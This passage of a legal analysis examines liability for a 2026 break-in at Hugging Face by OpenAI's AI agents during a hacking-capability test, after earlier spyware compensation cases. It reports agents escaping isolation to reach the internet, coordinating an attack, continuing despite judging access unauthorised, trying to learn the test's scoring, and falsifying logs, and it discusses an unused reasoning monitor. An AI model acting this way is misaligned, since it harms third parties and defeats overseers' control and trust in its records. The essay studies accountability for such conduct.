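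The British ruling gives some victims another way to claim compensation. Earlier in 2026 Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident in Britain, won a High Court case against Saudi Arabia over Pegasus on his phones. Anstis and colleagues report that the court awarded him about £100,000 for psychiatric injury and more than £2.5 million for lost earnings, because his depression had ended his career as a YouTube presenter. Victims can therefore recover financial losses that follow from a personal injury. Anstis and colleagues note that Saudi Arabia had stopped defending the case after losing on immunity, so no one seriously challenged the evidence. Similar claims are pending against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda.

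Shehabi and Mohammed, who filed their claim in 2020, now have to prove in the High Court that Bahrain operated the spyware and that it caused their injuries. If they win and Bahrain refuses to pay, they will face immunity again, because British courts generally cannot seize a foreign state's property unless the state uses it for commercial purposes.

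## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had picked the target, whereas in the spyware cases people working for a government decided whose computers to enter. Both companies are private, so state responsibility and immunity do not apply, and any claim depends on ordinary tort and criminal law.

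### Findings and allegations

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets and has offices in New York and Paris. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models had broken in while it was testing how well they could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says the agents were supposed to have no internet access. They got online anyway, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

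Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

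California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| | OpenAI's account | METR's findings | California's allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ordered it** | "No human directed" it | Agents joined although their reasoning recognised it was outside their tasks | Nobody, but it was "entirely foreseeable" |
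| **Earlier warnings** | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but leaders handling a July security incident did not grasp its significance | Outside the inquiry | OpenAI ignored or missed the signs |
| **How OpenAI found out** | Its own alert on 19 July, which it linked to Hugging Face the next day | Outside the inquiry | Hugging Face told it, days later |
| **Other incidents** | Agents used accounts on four other services during the attack | Outside the inquiry | Over 80 losses of control during testing, some affecting foreign government databases |

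The two accounts of how OpenAI found out about the attack cannot both be right. If OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, it will find it harder to argue that it was supervising its agents properly.

The defendants in the California case are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesman as saying the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter. No ruling is known as of early December.

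An earlier private suit is also pending. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not known to have sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

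### Who could answer for it

The agents cannot be defendants, because no legal system involved treats software as a person. Proposals exist to change that, but the victim would still have little to collect from an agent that owns nothing.

A company has already tried to put the responsibility on its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and awarded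 Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

*Moffatt* is of limited help to Hugging Face. It is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not merely because the chatbot was wrong. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so it would have to establish that OpenAI owed it a duty of care.

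Individual employees could be liable for their own carelessness, for example if someone saw the agents reaching the internet in May and told nobody. But California law generally makes employers reimburse staff for losses they incur doing their jobs, so OpenAI would probably end up paying most of any judgment against an engineer. California's complaint leaves room for 100 unnamed defendants, which is routine in that state's courts. Executives are more exposed if they took part in the decisions. The Florida Attorney General is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable in a separate suit over ChatGPT.

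OpenAI had developed the agents and was running them, so it is the obvious defendant. Suppose instead that a bank had rented the same agents to test its own security and they had broken into one of its suppliers. The bank would have chosen the task and the agents' permissions, while OpenAI would have trained the model and built the safeguards. OpenAI found that its model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions in place. If the bank had left such safeguards on, it could fairly say it had relied on OpenAI, but if it had switched them off, it would have taken over much of OpenAI's responsibility.

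### Negligence

A negligence claim best fits a break-in nobody ordered, because it depends on how carefully people acted before the harm, whatever they intended. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused reasonably foreseeable loss.

OpenAI could argue that the attack was not foreseeable. It called the incident "unprecedented", and the agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. But a claimant need only show that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, not that OpenAI could have predicted the route or the victim. OpenAI was testing the agents because they might be good at breaking into computers.

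The design of the test also increased the risk. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR found that some of the tasks were impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, 93 per cent came from those 198. OpenAI had therefore given its very persistent hacking agents problems that they could not solve by permitted means. OpenAI identified this as one of the causes in its own analysis.

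The precautions OpenAI left out are the best evidence of breach of duty. It already had monitoring software that reads an agent's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but did not run it on this test. OpenAI found that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That version may be better than the one it had in July, so the finding does not quite prove that July's monitor would have worked. Still, it is hard to call a precaution unreasonable when the company has already built it and uses it elsewhere.

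OpenAI has since tightened its controls, but under California's evidence rules a claimant cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. The rule stops companies from putting off repairs for fear of lawsuits. It generally does not cover what OpenAI disclosed about events before the attack, such as what its staff saw in May.

The kind of loss Hugging Face suffered would be a harder problem for its claim. American courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income, and in 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled against them because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face's costs were probably mostly staff time and investigation. It could argue that the agents damaged its servers, or that it was attacked directly,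 unlike a shop that merely lost customers. The second argument seems stronger, since the rule exists mainly to prevent an unlimited number of claims and Hugging Face was the only company whose servers the agents took over.

OpenAI could also argue that others share the blame. The makers of the flawed software, the users who left Hugging Face passwords exposed and Hugging Face itself might each have been careless, and a California jury can divide fault among them. But previously unknown flaws are weak evidence of carelessness, and an intruder usually cannot reduce its liability by pointing to poor security.

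### Should the law treat an AI agent like an employee?

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. If this applied to AI agents, Hugging Face would need to prove only that the agents' conduct would have been wrongful if people had done it, not that OpenAI had tested its models carelessly.

The usual objection is that an AI agent is an agent only in the everyday sense. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, says that computer programs cannot be agents and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot consent, owe loyalty or repay the principal for the damage it does.

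The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, reached a similar result for England and Wales in its July 2026 legal statement on liability for harm caused by AI. AI has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else is vicariously liable. An employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. The statement does not bind judges, and it covers only private law, not criminal liability. Because it describes existing law, it also cannot settle questions that no English court has decided, such as how well a developer must contain a model to protect strangers when testing its hacking skills.

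Supporters of agency law think these objections put too much weight on definitions. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that the law has long dealt with people who delegate decisions and cannot foresee every one of them. It has rules on how far an agent's authority extends, when an outsider may rely on it and what happens when the agent exceeds it. A rule that treats software as a mere tool has no such provisions, so it either binds a user to every contract that a malfunctioning program makes or leaves judges to invent exceptions.

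Agency law is more useful for contracts than for the break-in. If an agent buys the wrong goods, a court can ask what its user authorised and what the seller reasonably believed. But Hugging Face made no deal with the agents and never relied on their authority. The agents' exchanges also show how little the idea of authority helps here. One agent stopped because it reasoned that an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO", although under agency law a fellow agent cannot give permission that the principal never gave.

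Vicarious liability also has a limit that could favour OpenAI. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a private grudge and not doing his job. OpenAI could argue that its agents had likewise abandoned their work, since one wrote that it had "diverged" from its assigned task. Hugging Face could reply that the agents had no grudge and broke in to score better on the test OpenAI had set them. That reply is convincing for most of the agents, but the limit creates a bad incentive because operators would have a better defence the further their agents strayed.

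In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest a way to avoid relying on the definitions. Because AI has no intentions, they would judge its actions by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use it responsible. This keeps the useful part of the employment rule without having to decide whether software can consent. Lawmakers who want developers to pay for harm even when they were careful can say so directly and leave out the exception for agents that stray from their tasks. Courts are less likely to adopt such a rule on their own.

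### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but only if someone put the product on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to the public, played a smaller part, and the copies involved were running without their normal safeguards. To apply the rule here, a court would have to treat an internal experiment as a product, which would stretch the rule a long way.

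Product liability fits the bank in the earlier example better, because the developer would have sold it the agent. In many places, the law is still unsettled on whether software counts as a product. Florida's case over ChatGPT may help settle this in that state, since two of its ten counts are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. English law has not settled whether downloaded software is a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The EU's 2024 directive does cover software, but only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not.

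### Whose intention counts as the hacker's?

Hacking laws normally require a guilty state of mind. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally" enters a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue, but expressly bars suits over negligent software design. A court can convict an American company based on the acts and intentions of an employee working for its benefit. According to OpenAI, no employee intended to enter Hugging Face's computers.

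The agents' reasoning reads very much like guilty knowledge. One wrote that the access was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. If an employee had written that in an email, prosecutors would make it central to their case. But in criminal law, guilty knowledge must be a person's, and no one at OpenAI had read those words when the agent wrote them.

*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case about cryptocurrency, shows how a court can look to the person behind a program. B2C2 traded on Quoine's exchange with its own software, which offered to sell one ether for ten bitcoin if it could not find market prices. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off those prices, and the program sold ether at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 must have known.

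Programs have no knowledge of their own, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority of the Court of Appeal held that the programmer's did, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the ten-bitcoin price as a precaution and had not expected anyone to buy at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

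The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always responded to a given input as its programmer had specified. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, trained the model by rewarding successful results, and nobody wrote a rule that led it to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test systems became more common during training, which had reinforced them. Someone who knew this in June would have known that the agents might try to escape, but not that they would attack a particular company.

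If a court applied *Quoine* to the break-in, it would look at what OpenAI's staff knew before 11 July. The reports of forbidden internet access in late May are the strongest evidence so far. Under American law, a person can act "knowingly" if he is practically certain of a result, or if he strongly suspects it and deliberately avoids finding out. A few scattered reports probably fall short of that. But a company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times would find it increasingly hard to claim that it did not expect the next incident. The 80 incidents that California alleges could therefore matter more in a prosecution for a future attack than in one for July's.

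British law has much the same gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover a company that carelessly or recklessly lets such a system loose. One offence in the Act covers recklessness about damage, but the accused must still know that the access is unauthorised. A new offence of recklessly running a system that can attack others would fill the gap, though it would have to allow developers to test what their models can do.

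### How the two lawsuits deal with intent

LASST's suit addresses the intent problem by accusing OpenAI of "knowingly and without permission" accessing Hugging Face's systems, in breach of California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit also cites section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

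That section removes an excuse, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can deny this without arguing that its agents acted independently. Defendants can also still dispute causation and foreseeability. Another difficulty is that the section applies to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents did not break into LASST's computers. The computer crime law gives the right to sue to the owners and lessees of the systems concerned, so Hugging Face would be a much stronger claimant on the same facts.

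Bonta's complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the public shares. On this approach, the wrong is what people at OpenAI did, such as testing dangerous models without proper controls and telling the public that the controls were sound, so the complaint does not need to attribute the agents' conduct to OpenAI. Whether OpenAI knew of the danger may still matter, since California judges have considered that in earlier nuisance cases, but knowledge of a danger is much easier to prove than intent to break in.

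This makes his case more likely to succeed than LASST's, but it does little for Hugging Face. Bonta wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of the 700 attacking agents as a separate violation, the two defendants would together owe up to $3.5 million in penalties, none of which would compensate Hugging Face.

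### Which country's courts and law

California's courts clearly have jurisdiction over OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. Both of its main legal entities are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts would also have jurisdiction. A victim elsewhere might still prefer to sue at home, and French courts can hear claims over harm suffered in France.

A French judge would then apply the EU's Rome II regulation, which generally selects the law of the country where the direct damage occurred, even if the conduct that caused it took place elsewhere. That rule is easy to apply to a collision, which has one place of impact, but the damage from this attack may have occurred in several countries. OpenAI reports that the agents took passwords from Hugging Face machines in four regions, and Hugging Face's staff may have responded from several countries. The judge might have to apply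 a different law to each share of the damage or find one country with a manifestly closer connection. The judge could not use the law of the parties' common home instead, because Rome II treats each American state with its own tort law as a separate country, and Hugging Face's American base, in New York, is not in the same state as OpenAI's.

The choice of law could affect the result. If a French or New York court did not apply California law, section 1714.46 would not stop OpenAI from trying to argue that its agents had acted by themselves. A California court might not apply its own law either. If the laws of two places conflict, it applies the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. California has a strong interest in how a company tests AI on its territory, so its law is the most likely choice in its own courts. A victim who wins abroad would have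 to enforce the judgment in the United States, where California's courts recognise many foreign awards of damages but not fines or penalties.

Criminal jurisdiction reaches further than civil jurisdiction in some countries. British prosecutors can act if the targeted computer was in Britain, even if the accused was never there. This is little help here, because a country can extradite only a person, and no person is known to have had the necessary intent.

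Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign governments' health databases. If that is true, a foreign state would be the victim, unlike in the Ethiopian and Bahraini cases, where a state did the hacking and claimed immunity. The foreign government could sue OpenAI, a private company with no immunity, in California like anyone else. It would have trouble holding the United States responsible, because no American state organ carried out the break-ins and nobody suggests that officials ordered or controlled them.

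### Proving whose agents they were

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it before it knew whose agent it was. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had used other people's accounts, so the records could have implicated innocent account holders. The public learned who was behind the attack because OpenAI connected it to its own test and disclosed this. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

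OpenAI's admission is good evidence against the company in court. If OpenAI had kept quiet, a claimant would have needed its internal records to link a particular test to particular events on Hugging Face's servers. Matching times and actions in both companies' records would be strong proof of that link.

OpenAI's internal records also have flaws. METR found that agents had tried to falsify logs of their own actions because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read them. About 7 per cent of the logs METR evaluated were false in places, always on a small scale. METR's staff also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable. These problems cast little doubt on the main facts, which OpenAI accepts, but they would matter in a dispute over a detail, such as which agent took a particular file or whether a person had stepped in.

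OpenAI also controls who sees the records. It could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR wrote that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to the conclusions. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported in August that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything connected with the attack. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. Bonta complains that his subpoenas produced mostly published material and redacted messages. A lawsuit gives him stronger powers, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and punish it if it refuses.

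A victim of an agent running on a freely downloadable model would be much worse off. No developer would hold the logs, the operator could delete them, and nobody would be likely to come forward. If several operators' agents had been inside the same system, the victim might not be able to show which had done the damage. A California court dealt with a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. That rule would help a victim who had identified two careless operators, but not a victim who could not identify the operator.
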